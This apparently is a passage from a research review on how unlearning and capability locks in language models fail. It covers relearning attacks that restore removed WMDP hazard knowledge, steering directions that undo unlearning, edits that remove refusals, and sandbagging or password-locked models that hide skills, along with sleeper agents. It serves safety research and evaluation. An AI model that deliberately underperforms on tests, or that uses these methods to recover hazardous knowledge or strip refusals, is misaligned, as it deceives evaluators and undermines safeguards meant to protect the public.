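Developers can also train against bad behaviour directly, or train a model in the values that should prevent it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared these approaches in older Claude models. Training on examples that resembled a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test built around fictional dilemmas. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

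Here, training in a general way of reasoning generalized further than training away specific failures. But the two kinds of training data differ in many ways besides whether they teach or suppress behaviour, and a broad set of examples of what to avoid might also have generalized. Teaching good character does not reliably have broad effects either. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

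## Unlearned knowledge under new wordings, new languages and relearning

Developers can use fine-tuning to make a model forget, for example to honour a privacy request or to keep a public model from helping with biological weapons. This training, called unlearning, aims to remove chosen knowledge, the forget set, while keeping other knowledge, which the retain set represents. Training a new model without the forget set would be more reliable, but it usually costs too much. Most unlearning methods suppress knowledge less widely than their standard tests suggest, and brief further training often brings much of it back.

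### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability *p* that the model assigns to a text. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimizing

loss = average of log *p* over the forget set

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting *p* from 10% to 1% reduces it by 2.3, and so does cutting *p* from 1% to 0.1%, so training keeps lowering *p* long after the model has stopped producing the text. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that gradient ascent reduced a combined score for general ability to zero in all three models compared. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

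Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of bad answers and weakens the push as the model abandons them. If *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave a text, and *q* = *p*/*p*₀, the loss is

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + *q*^β)

where β sets how quickly the push weakens. The push on log *p* is 2*q*^β / (1 + *q*^β), compared with a constant 1 for gradient ascent. With β = 1, it starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and falls to 0.02 at a hundredth. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, note that it never reaches zero, so the model continues to change after it has forgotten enough. In the comparison by Lizzo and Heck, NPO still cut the ability score of a Llama 3 model from 0.62 to 0.23.

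Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations instead of targeting its output. It picks a random direction *u* and a length *c*, and trains the model to move its activations on the forget set towards that point:

loss = average over texts of the sum of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² over their tokens

Here *h* is the activation at a token in a chosen layer. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Later layers then receive a signal largely unrelated to the question.

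Other methods train the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, so it learns a new reply as well as stopping giving the correct one. None of these losses directly measures whether the information is still in the weights, so a model can achieve a low loss either by deleting a fact or by learning not to use it.

### TOFU and WMDP

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether a model can forget what it learned about invented authors. It contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They can also train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten.

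The comparison model shows how a model should score after successful forgetting. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues asked such a model about the authors missing from its training data, its answers still had a word-overlap score of 0.41 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it had learned how TOFU answers usually sound. An unlearned model that scores zero has therefore lost more than the facts it was meant to forget.

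TOFU's own criterion compares how strongly the unlearned model and the comparison model favour correct answers over altered ones. The unlearned model passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference (*p* > 0.1, where *p* is now the test's p-value). Passing does not show that the two models are the same.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, stress that TOFU and WMDP pose different problems. TOFU mostly tests whether a method can undo some recent fine-tuning, while WMDP tests whether it can remove a capability the model built up from many texts.

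### New wordings and question formats

Forgetting can depend on how the model has to phrase its answer. In February 2026, Yoon, Hong and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that standard unlearning suppresses sentence templates more than the facts inside them. They had a Llama 2 model forget ten authors from the TOFU dataset, then asked it for the authors' full names. A typical question gives a place and date of birth, and the answer repeats them in a stock sentence before naming the author. As unlearning went on, the stock words became much less likely relative to the names.

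To check that this mattered, Yoon and colleagues supplied the stock opening and let the model finish the sentence. The model then gave the exact name about 90% of the time, even at stages of unlearning when it rarely answered the plain question. The percentage is rough because there were at most ten names to recover, but the gap is large. The model had mainly stopped producing the opening that usually led to the name. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-Neo, which could still recite many unlearned passages when the prompt started or ended at a different point.

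More varied training examples largely solved the problem. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. With these examples, supplying the opening recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage, with a word-overlap score of 0.41 instead of 0.10 on the authors the model was meant to retain. How widely a model forgets therefore depends partly on the examples used for unlearning.

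Changing the format of a question can be a harder test of unlearning than rewording it. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, made a model that handles images and text forget three celebrities while remembering seven others. They asked it to name the person in a photograph, asked again in other words, then asked whether the photograph showed a particular person. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of questions about the forgotten celebrities that the model did not answer correctly.

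| Method | Name the person | Reworded | Yes or no | Retained people named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 22.7 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 81.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 15.3 | 0.9 |
| RMU | 54.0 | 98.0 | 23.3 | 40.6 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 | 100 | 59.0 | 86.9 |
| HFRU | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 99.1 |

After unlearning with SimNPO, the model seems to have lost the celebrities completely until the question supplies the name. SimNPO also stopped the model from naming the people it was supposed to remember, so it damaged naming in general and left much of the recognition intact. The yes/no scores may overstate that recognition, because the correct answer appears always to be yes and a model biased towards yes would score well.

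HFRU did well in every format. It retrains only the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, so the language part no longer receives the features that identify the person. Suppression can evidently carry over to new questions if it acts on something they all require. HFRU also remained effective when Lin and colleagues added a hint about the person's career, whereas the same hint cut RMU's forgetting score from 54.0% to 20.7%.

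### Forgetting in one language and asking in another

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, then trained it to say that it didn't know the facts about two authors. They tried five languages for each step. A separate model judged whether its answers matched the correct ones. The table shows how many points the score fell when the researchers asked in the language the model had learned the facts in. Negative numbers mean the score rose.

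| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 3 | 86 | 10 | 8 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 95 |

Unlearning worked well in the language used for it but much less well in other languages. Unlearning in English had the strongest effect on other languages, especially German and Turkish, which share its alphabet. Gradient ascent and NPO produced similar patterns.

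The same experiment shows how far teaching the facts carried over, which allows an unusually direct comparison between eliciting answers and suppressing them. Unlearning in a different language lowered the score by 12.6 points on average. Models taught in one language scored 10.5 on average when questioned in another, though some of that may be guesswork. When Xiang and colleagues told the models to answer in the language of the facts, the average rose to about 31. (These averages are calculated from the published tables and do not appear in the paper.)

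On average, teaching carried over to other languages about as well as unlearning did, or better if the model could answer in the original language, so the averages don't support a general advantage for suppression. Individual language pairs differ a lot. Unlearning in English lowered scores on facts learned in Turkish by 55 points, while teaching in English raised scores on Turkish questions only to 10, or to 37 when the model replied in English.

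Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, trained Aya-Expanse 8B on the TOFU facts in ten languages and then unlearned some of them in one language at a time. This is closer to the case of a famous person or a well-known technique, which a model learns about in many languages. Forgetting stayed mostly in the language used for unlearning, with some spread between related or widely used languages such as English and French. The pattern hardly depended on the unlearning method, with a correlation of 0.91 between the results for gradient difference and NPO across pairs of languages.

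Whether unlearning transfers to another language can depend on the script. Lizzo and Heck used their own method, UNLEARN, which finds and removes the directions in the weights that carry a set of facts. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model passed TOFU's criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed on the same questions in Hindi written in Devanagari, its usual script. Unlearning in Hindi transferred even less consistently to the other languages.

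Their broader comparison, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), suggests a reason. Removing the directions that several languages shared made the model forget in all of them, while removing the directions specific to one language affected mainly that language. Unlearning in several languages at once also improved forgetting in a language left out of the unlearning. As with varied wordings, more varied examples seem to make the training act on something that the different versions of a question have in common.

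Wider forgetting is useful only if it doesn't affect knowledge the model should keep. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, paired each fact to forget with a similar one to keep, such as facts about two hurricanes in the same season. They asked about every fact in ten languages and four wordings. None of the six methods they tested on Llama-3.1-8B reliably controlled how far forgetting spread. Forgetting was incomplete when it was meant to cover all languages, and it spread to other languages when it was meant to affect only one. Some models also kept nearly normal scores on a general multilingual test while losing many of the similar facts they were meant to keep.

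Unlearning does similar damage to neighbouring subjects on WMDP. Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 48% of its original value on the hazardous questions and by 28% on ordinary virology, college biology and computer security questions. Unlearning can therefore affect facts that developers want to keep and still miss other versions of the questions they want to block.

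### A shared direction that hides the answers

Xiang and colleagues compared their models' activations before and after unlearning. The activations changed little in the early and middle layers, and most of the difference appeared in later layers, where the model prepares its output. The unlearned model's activations also didn't return to those of the base model, which had never learned the facts. Similar activations don't prove that the facts are still in the model, so the researchers tried to recover them.

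They took a copy of the model that still knew the facts and made it forget a different set of authors. For each layer, they averaged the change in its activations on English questions. This gave a direction that should reflect unlearning in general, without information about the original forgotten authors. Subtracting it from the original unlearned model restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma-2-9B, without retraining. It also restored some answers in the other four languages. Random directions of the same size helped much less.

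The researchers chose the strength that restored the most answers, so these figures are a best case for recovery, but they are still strong evidence that much of the information stayed in the model. A direction computed from English also worked in other languages, as it did for refusal in Bashkir and Tajik.

If a model suppresses many facts in the same way, the suppression is easier to undo, because a change that uncovers a few of those facts will probably uncover the rest.

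### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning attack briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model to test whether the forgotten knowledge returns. Early versions retrained the model on the forget set itself. Fast recovery in that setup suggests that the knowledge was still there, but the model could also be learning the facts again from the retraining examples.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed an experiment that separates these possibilities. They divided the forget set into two parts, T and V, so that knowing the facts in one part helps as little as possible in guessing the facts in the other. The researcher makes the model unlearn both parts, retrains it on T and tests it on V. Suppose a model unlearns the dates of 100 historical events and is then retrained on 80 of them. Knowing those 80 dates is almost no help in guessing the other 20, so if the model now gets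 the 20 right, it must have kept them in its weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites recovery rates above 88% from that original work and repeats the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 80% of each forget set in T. The table gives accuracy for RMU in per cent, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Forget set | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Share of the loss recovered |
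|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% |

The result for dates is the most informative because knowing when one event happened rarely helps with the date of another, whereas studying some biology questions might teach a model enough to answer others. On dates, the model still recovered nearly 90% of what it had lost.

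Ataee and Triantafillou obtained similar results when they gave models that had unlearned WMDP a fixed amount of retraining. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a later version, Adaptive-RMU. Gradient ascent had reduced accuracy by 55% of its original value, to the guessing level of 25%, which implies that the original model scored about 56%. On that estimate, RMU had removed about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU about 30, so retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

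They also asked whether the internal effect of unlearning predicts how much a model will recover. For each weight, they squared the gradient of the loss on hazardous text and averaged it over many texts. This measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They then compared the values before and after unlearning:

change = (distance between the old and new values) / (size of the old values)

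Across 11 unlearned models, this change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained in relearning. Models with larger internal changes thus tended to recover more, although one would expect them to recover less if larger changes meant more thorough deletion.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the 11 models had barely changed during unlearning and had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to recover. Another three had collapsed. Gradient ascent, for instance, had ruined one model's predictions on ordinary text, and that model regained at most 0.01 in accuracy. Without the collapsed models, the rank correlation was 0.68, but with only eight models left it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between models that unlearning changed and models that it barely changed.

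A test that measures only recovery would rank the collapsed models among the most secure, although they are useless, so resistance to relearning is informative only in a model that still works.

### Relearning from harmless data

Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the new data contain none of it. Yoon and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models recovered passages of a Harry Potter novel after training on general descriptions of its characters, and recovered knowledge of business after training on chemistry questions. This matters in practice because many companies fine-tune models on their own data and could undo the unlearning by accident.

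The subject of the retraining data may matter less than the amount of training. On a benchmark called BLUR, data closely related to the unlearned subject restored the most knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues noticed that the related data sets were also larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every data set the same number of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even Latin filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. They measured recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of that effect may come from the model regaining its fluency.

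They then separated subject from sentence form in TOFU. One group of examples asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same words as the forgotten questions. The figures are the percentage of forgotten names the model produced in one comparison.

| Steps of retraining | Same authors, different questions | Different authors, same kind of question |
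|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 |

The examples about the same authors did not help, even though they contained the authors' names. They may have been poor reminders, since the name usually appeared in the question and the test required the model to produce it. But the other column is hard to explain unless the names were still in the model, because information about a writer from Taipei does not reveal the name of one from Kuwait City.

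The template finding provides an explanation. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock form of the question and answer, and retraining on that form with questions about other authors restored it, along with the names that normally follow. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording used for unlearning, the names did not return after 50 or more unlearning steps. Models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" lost the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but recovered more of them.

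A test on biomedical text gave a similar but less certain result. Yoon and colleagues kept the sentence structure of a forgotten passage but replaced its key terms with unrelated words. Training on this altered passage restored almost all the model's answers about the original. But the altered passage still named the enzymes it was about, and there are only five example questions, so sentence form may not fully explain the recovery.

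Retraining on unrelated data does not always restore unlearned knowledge. Lin and colleagues retrained their image models on up to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the forgotten celebrities. The models became no better at recognising those celebrities and worse at recognising the people they were supposed to remember. Retraining on pictures of the forgotten celebrities did restore recognition in most models. For SLUG, a method that changes only a selected part of the model, retraining on 1% of the original pictures undid more than 80% of the forgetting. MMUnlearner withstood retraining on up to about half of the original pictures.

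These results fit the idea that retraining must reverse the particular change unlearning made in order to restore the knowledge. Retraining on questions in the same form does this for TOFU, but unrelated pictures apparently don't have that effect for faces. However, the experiments use different kinds of model and were not designed to be compared.

### Large and minor components

Xiao and colleagues propose a more general explanation for why relearning is fast. They collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A few large components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. The large components tend to reflect what many texts share, while the minor ones carry more of what is specific to each text.

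Gradient ascent and the other methods they examined changed mostly the large components. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, and reversed changes to the minor components much less. For a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derived the share of the change that relearning undoes along component *k*:

share undone ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*c*σₖ²*n*)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c*σₖ² is 1 for a large component and 0.01 for a minor one. After three steps, retraining has undone 95% of the change along the large component but only 3% along the minor one, which would take about 300 steps to reach 95%. Under this formula, retraining takes longer to undo the change along minor components but eventually does so. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the retraining signal along minor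 components is too inconsistent to restore them fully, even in the long run.

The account helps explain why retraining on T restores V. Different facts share the large components, so correcting these components for one set of facts corrects them for the others. The single direction that Xiang and colleagues used to uncover forgotten authors is also consistent with this account.

Xiao and colleagues turned the idea into minor component unlearning (MCU), which deletes the average activation and the largest components from *h* before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to act on the minor components. They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of MLP layers perpendicular to their original values. They also combined MCU with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes large components from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on the computer security questions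 and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the original model scored 65.1%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The best combination kept accuracy to 31.6% after retraining and left general knowledge almost intact. MCU contributed little by itself. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which takes a similar approach, and adding MCU lowered the final accuracy by another 5.6 points. Measuring the recovery in accuracy overstates MCU's contribution, because the model without MCU started at 20.2%, below chance, and could gain almost 5 points without recovering any knowledge.

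A further comparison supports the distinction between large and minor components. Removing 32 middle-sized components instead of the largest ones left accuracy after retraining at 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions left it at 37.6%, both about the same as without MCU. MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but it can be sensitive to its settings. On the biology questions, removing only two components increased recovery, raising accuracy after retraining from 29.7% to 36.7%, while removing four lowered it to 24.3%.

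### A model that never learned the facts

Defenders of unlearning can reply that relearning is weak evidence against it, because anyone with enough data can teach a model almost anything. On this view, unlearning has succeeded if teaching the model the removed knowledge again is as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it.

The reply is a good objection to tests that retrain on the forget set itself. If an unlearned model needs 100 examples to answer WMDP questions again, that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many a model that never had the knowledge would need. If that model would also need 100, the unlearning was as good as never learning, but if it would need 10,000, the unlearned model started with a large advantage.

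This objection is weaker against tests that retrain on T and check V, because T does not contain the answers. It still helps to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned either part, because retraining can teach a model the format of the test, how the wrong options usually look, or some general biology. Suppose that after the same retraining on T, the unlearned model scores 55% on V and the comparison model scores 30%, where guessing would score 25%. Then about 25 points of the unlearned model's score come from knowledge that unlearning left behind, and only about 5 come from the retraining.

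The usual methods hid much of the knowledge they were meant to remove, and a comparison with a model that never learned it is unlikely to change that conclusion. Such a model would have to guess most of the dates of the events in V, while the model unlearned with RMU got 64.3% right. Similarly, a model that never learned the TOFU names could hardly guess them after training on other authors.

The comparison matters more for the best results. After retraining on T, the strongest version of MCU scored 31.6% on computer security, 6.6 points above guessing. Those extra points could come from knowledge the method failed to remove, or from what any model would learn by studying the other questions. TOFU makes it easy to train a model that never saw the facts. For WMDP, researchers would have to train one from scratch on text without the hazardous material. That would be far more expensive, but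 it would show how close the method comes to real deletion.

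## Locked skills and removed refusals after further training

Knowledge suppressed by unlearning often returns after brief retraining. Further training can also restore refusals that researchers have removed and skills that a model has learned to hide, so recovery is not limited to facts, which are hard to delete completely.

### Refusals that return

Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed or weakened the refusal direction, so the models refused less. The other strengthened a direction for brevity, so the models gave shorter answers. The researchers then gave each edited model ordinary further training, either supervised fine-tuning on example answers to general instructions or reinforcement learning to give answers that another model rated highly.

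The table shows the results for supervised fine-tuning. Refusals are the percentage of harmful requests refused, and length is the average number of tokens in an answer.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, edited | Refusals, fine-tuned | Length, original | Length, edited | Length, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 |
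| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 |

Both edits survived reinforcement learning, after which the models refused 7% of harmful requests and gave answers of 59.4 tokens on average. To measure how much of an edit's effect remained, Glass and colleagues calculated

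preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after edit)

For refusals in Llama-3.2-3B, preservation was (97 − 63) / (97 − 8) = 0.38, meaning 38% of the effect remained. After supervised fine-tuning, preservation averaged 0.31 for the refusal edit and 0.73 for the brevity edit.

This gap is weak evidence that suppressing a behaviour is less durable than promoting one. Glass and colleagues warn that the two scores are not directly comparable, because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100% while length has no such limit. The training data also opposed the refusal edit more than the brevity edit. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, but few examples contradicted the brevity edit. Even so, the brevity edit lost all of its effect in SOLAR and most of it in Qwen3.

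The scores also don't account for how the same training affects an unedited model. After supervised fine-tuning, unedited SOLAR refused 79% of harmful requests. The edited version refused 62%, which is 17 points lower, even though its preservation score is slightly negative. Across the five models, the unedited versions refused 94% on average and the edited ones 61%. The edit still had some effect, but the gap had shrunk from 84 points to 33.

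The refusals came back even though fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights. Models in which fine-tuning restored more of the deleted direction did not reliably recover more of the original behaviour. The models must have started refusing again through another mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Relearning unlearned facts seems to work differently, since Xiao and colleagues found that it mostly reverses the main changes that unlearning made.

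A suppressed refusal can therefore return, just as suppressed knowledge does. Refusals had to make up only a small share of the training data to restore the behavior. The edit evidently left much of the models' learned ability to refuse in place.

### Skills hidden behind a password

It is often unclear whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge it no longer shows. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. If a model performs well with the password, it must still have the skill.

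They then tried to recover the skills by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information.

Training on one example led the locked model to produce complete, correct answers to new problems. The model could already do the task, so training only had to change when it did so. In the memorization experiments, by contrast, triggering a recitation was much harder than blocking one.

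Unlocking also generalized widely. Training on examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. The lock generalized widely too, affecting subjects that were not in the locking data, but it failed after very little training.

Some results suggest that almost any training can weaken a lock. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have reinforced the lock, performance rose slightly on two of four tasks. Rewarding correct answers also weakened the lock, but only if the locked model sometimes produced them. This method failed in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model too weak to find correct solutions.

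In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested unlocking in a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid skills by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on tests. Another team tried to identify those two. Training on one correct example restored the hidden skills in both.

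How widely that training works may depend on how widely the model's skills were hidden. One of the two models underperformed on many tests, and training it on an example from a difficult science test also raised its score on a computer security test by 17 percentage points. The other model underperformed only on the security test, and training it on examples from other tests had almost no effect on its score there.

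Recovering a skill was easier than proving that a model had hidden it. Some models that hid nothing also improved by about 10 points after one example, and the investigating team classified only two of the five models correctly.

### Where the lock acts

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, examined what a lock does inside a model. They used prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answer science questions wrongly under certain conditions. They then calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it hid its skill and when it answered honestly.

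At a single layer, shifting the activations along that one direction back to their average for honest answers restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs. The median recovery was 96%. The correction worked only if applied after the model had added the signal to underperform and before it had computed its answer. In these models, suppression depended on a signal that a small change could remove, and the information needed for the right answer remained intact.

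The single-layer correction failed in all 15 runs on a more thorough lock made with circuit breaking, which retrains a model to push its activations far from their usual values across many layers. But the model still answered correctly when its attention heads could access the activations produced by a password. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one, so the model had apparently learned to respond to any text of that kind.

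Felix Hofstätter and colleagues combined password locks with circuit breaking in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the resulting models withstood prompting on coding tasks but not fine-tuning. Spreading suppression through a model can therefore make it harder to bypass by prompting, even if fine-tuning still removes it.

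### Adding random noise to the weights

Fine-tuning teaches a model something, so it is a complicated way to compare how fragile a skill is with how fragile the mechanism that hides it is. Random noise does not favour any behaviour. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added increasing amounts of noise to models' weights and measured

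improvement ratio = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

Some models were prompted to hide their skills, and others were password-locked. Mistral Large was given a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics, but it was not told to underperform. The table compares each model when it was hiding its skill and when it was not.

| Model and test | Not hiding | Hiding |
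|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge, prompted | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science, prompted | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge, locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school mathematics, locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics, note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

These results suggest that the lock, which suppresses the skill, was less durable than the skill itself, because the score rose and then fell as the noise increased. Suppose a locked model scores 10% but would score 80% without the lock. If some noise disables the lock on half the questions and lowers the model's underlying accuracy only to 70%, the score rises to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Stronger noise eventually ruins the skill as well, and the score falls. If noise destroyed the skill first, the score would never rise.

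Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate this effect. A model that deliberately answers wrongly may score 5% where guessing would score 25%, so noise that makes its answers random would raise its score fivefold without restoring any skill. The mathematics results are more convincing because guessing rarely gives the right number. With noise, two versions of Mistral Large rose from 66.6% to 100%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. But these were the best results from many noise settings, on a test of only 30 problems.

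### When the noise test fails

Tice and colleagues assumed that noise would almost never substantially improve a model that was already showing its full ability. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that such improvements become more common as models grow. They tested 1,000 random weight changes on each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A change that helped with one task often made the model worse at others.

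In one study, researchers made many random changes to the weights of ordinary models, kept the best versions, and combined their answers by majority vote. This improved performance about as much as standard reinforcement learning did, though some of the gain came from better formatting of answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar gains from adding fixed random numbers to the model's logits, without changing the weights. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the gains show that useful specialised models lie close to the original weights. Either way, an investigator who tries many random changes and keeps the best may see an improvement even in a model with no locked skills.

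The noise test was also unreliable in the 70-billion-parameter models that Taylor and colleagues studied. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was hiding its skill and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but the results overlapped too much to identify a hidden skill reliably. Models prompted to hide their skills had typically reached ratios of about 2, so the test may depend heavily on how the suppression was produced.

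The newest results show that noise and fine-tuning can have very different effects on the same lock. Finke and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen3.6 model to withhold hard-to-find flaws in code. They then added noise or fine-tuned the models on unrelated chat answers. The figures are the percentage of hard-to-find flaws that each model reported.

| Model | No change | With noise | After unrelated fine-tuning |
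|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 71.2 | 75.2 | 32.0 |
| Password-locked | 0.7 | 3.3 | 31.4 |
| Specially hardened | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Noise barely affected the password lock, although the experiment used only one noise strength, whereas Tice and colleagues tried about 100. Fine-tuning removed the lock almost completely, and the locked model then did as well as the unlocked model given the same training. That training also reduced the unlocked model's performance by more than half, so the skill was not especially durable either, though it was more durable than the lock.

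Suppression can be made more durable. Finke and colleagues trained the hardened model to keep withholding flaws even after further training. After 384 steps of unrelated fine-tuning, six times as many steps as in the table, it still reported at most 14% of them. After 512 steps it reported 40% and otherwise worked normally. With more training, its output became incoherent. The lock lasted much longer than an ordinary one but still failed before the model lost the skill. Training on a weaker model's answers to the same kind of problem broke the lock much sooner.

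### Why locked skills return so quickly

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer a possible reason why so little training is needed. They fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks and split the resulting change into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the improvement. Training only one fixed vector per layer raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters.

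If unlocking works in the same way, one example could teach the model a single constant shift that applies to every question. This would explain why unlocking spreads to new problems and why a correction along one direction often works. But Gröger and colleagues did not test locked models, and removing the constant shift still left 61% of the improvement, so fine-tuning can also change behaviour in other ways. A constant shift alone also produced most of the effect when they taught models to answer in a certain language, persona or format, so small changes can install new behaviour as well as remove a suppressor.

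The locks may be fragile because researchers add them at the end of training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning, though all eventually unlocked. Suppression that develops during a large model's main training may likewise last longer than these experiments suggest.

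Behaviour that researchers add can be just as fragile. "Sleeper agents" are models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears, so their training adds a behaviour instead of suppressing one. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that deliberately built test models may be "shallow", and notes that ordinary training can make small sleeper agents stop responding to their triggers. Password locks may therefore fail quickly more because training added them late and lightly than because they suppress behaviour.

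## What the evidence means for choosing safety interventions

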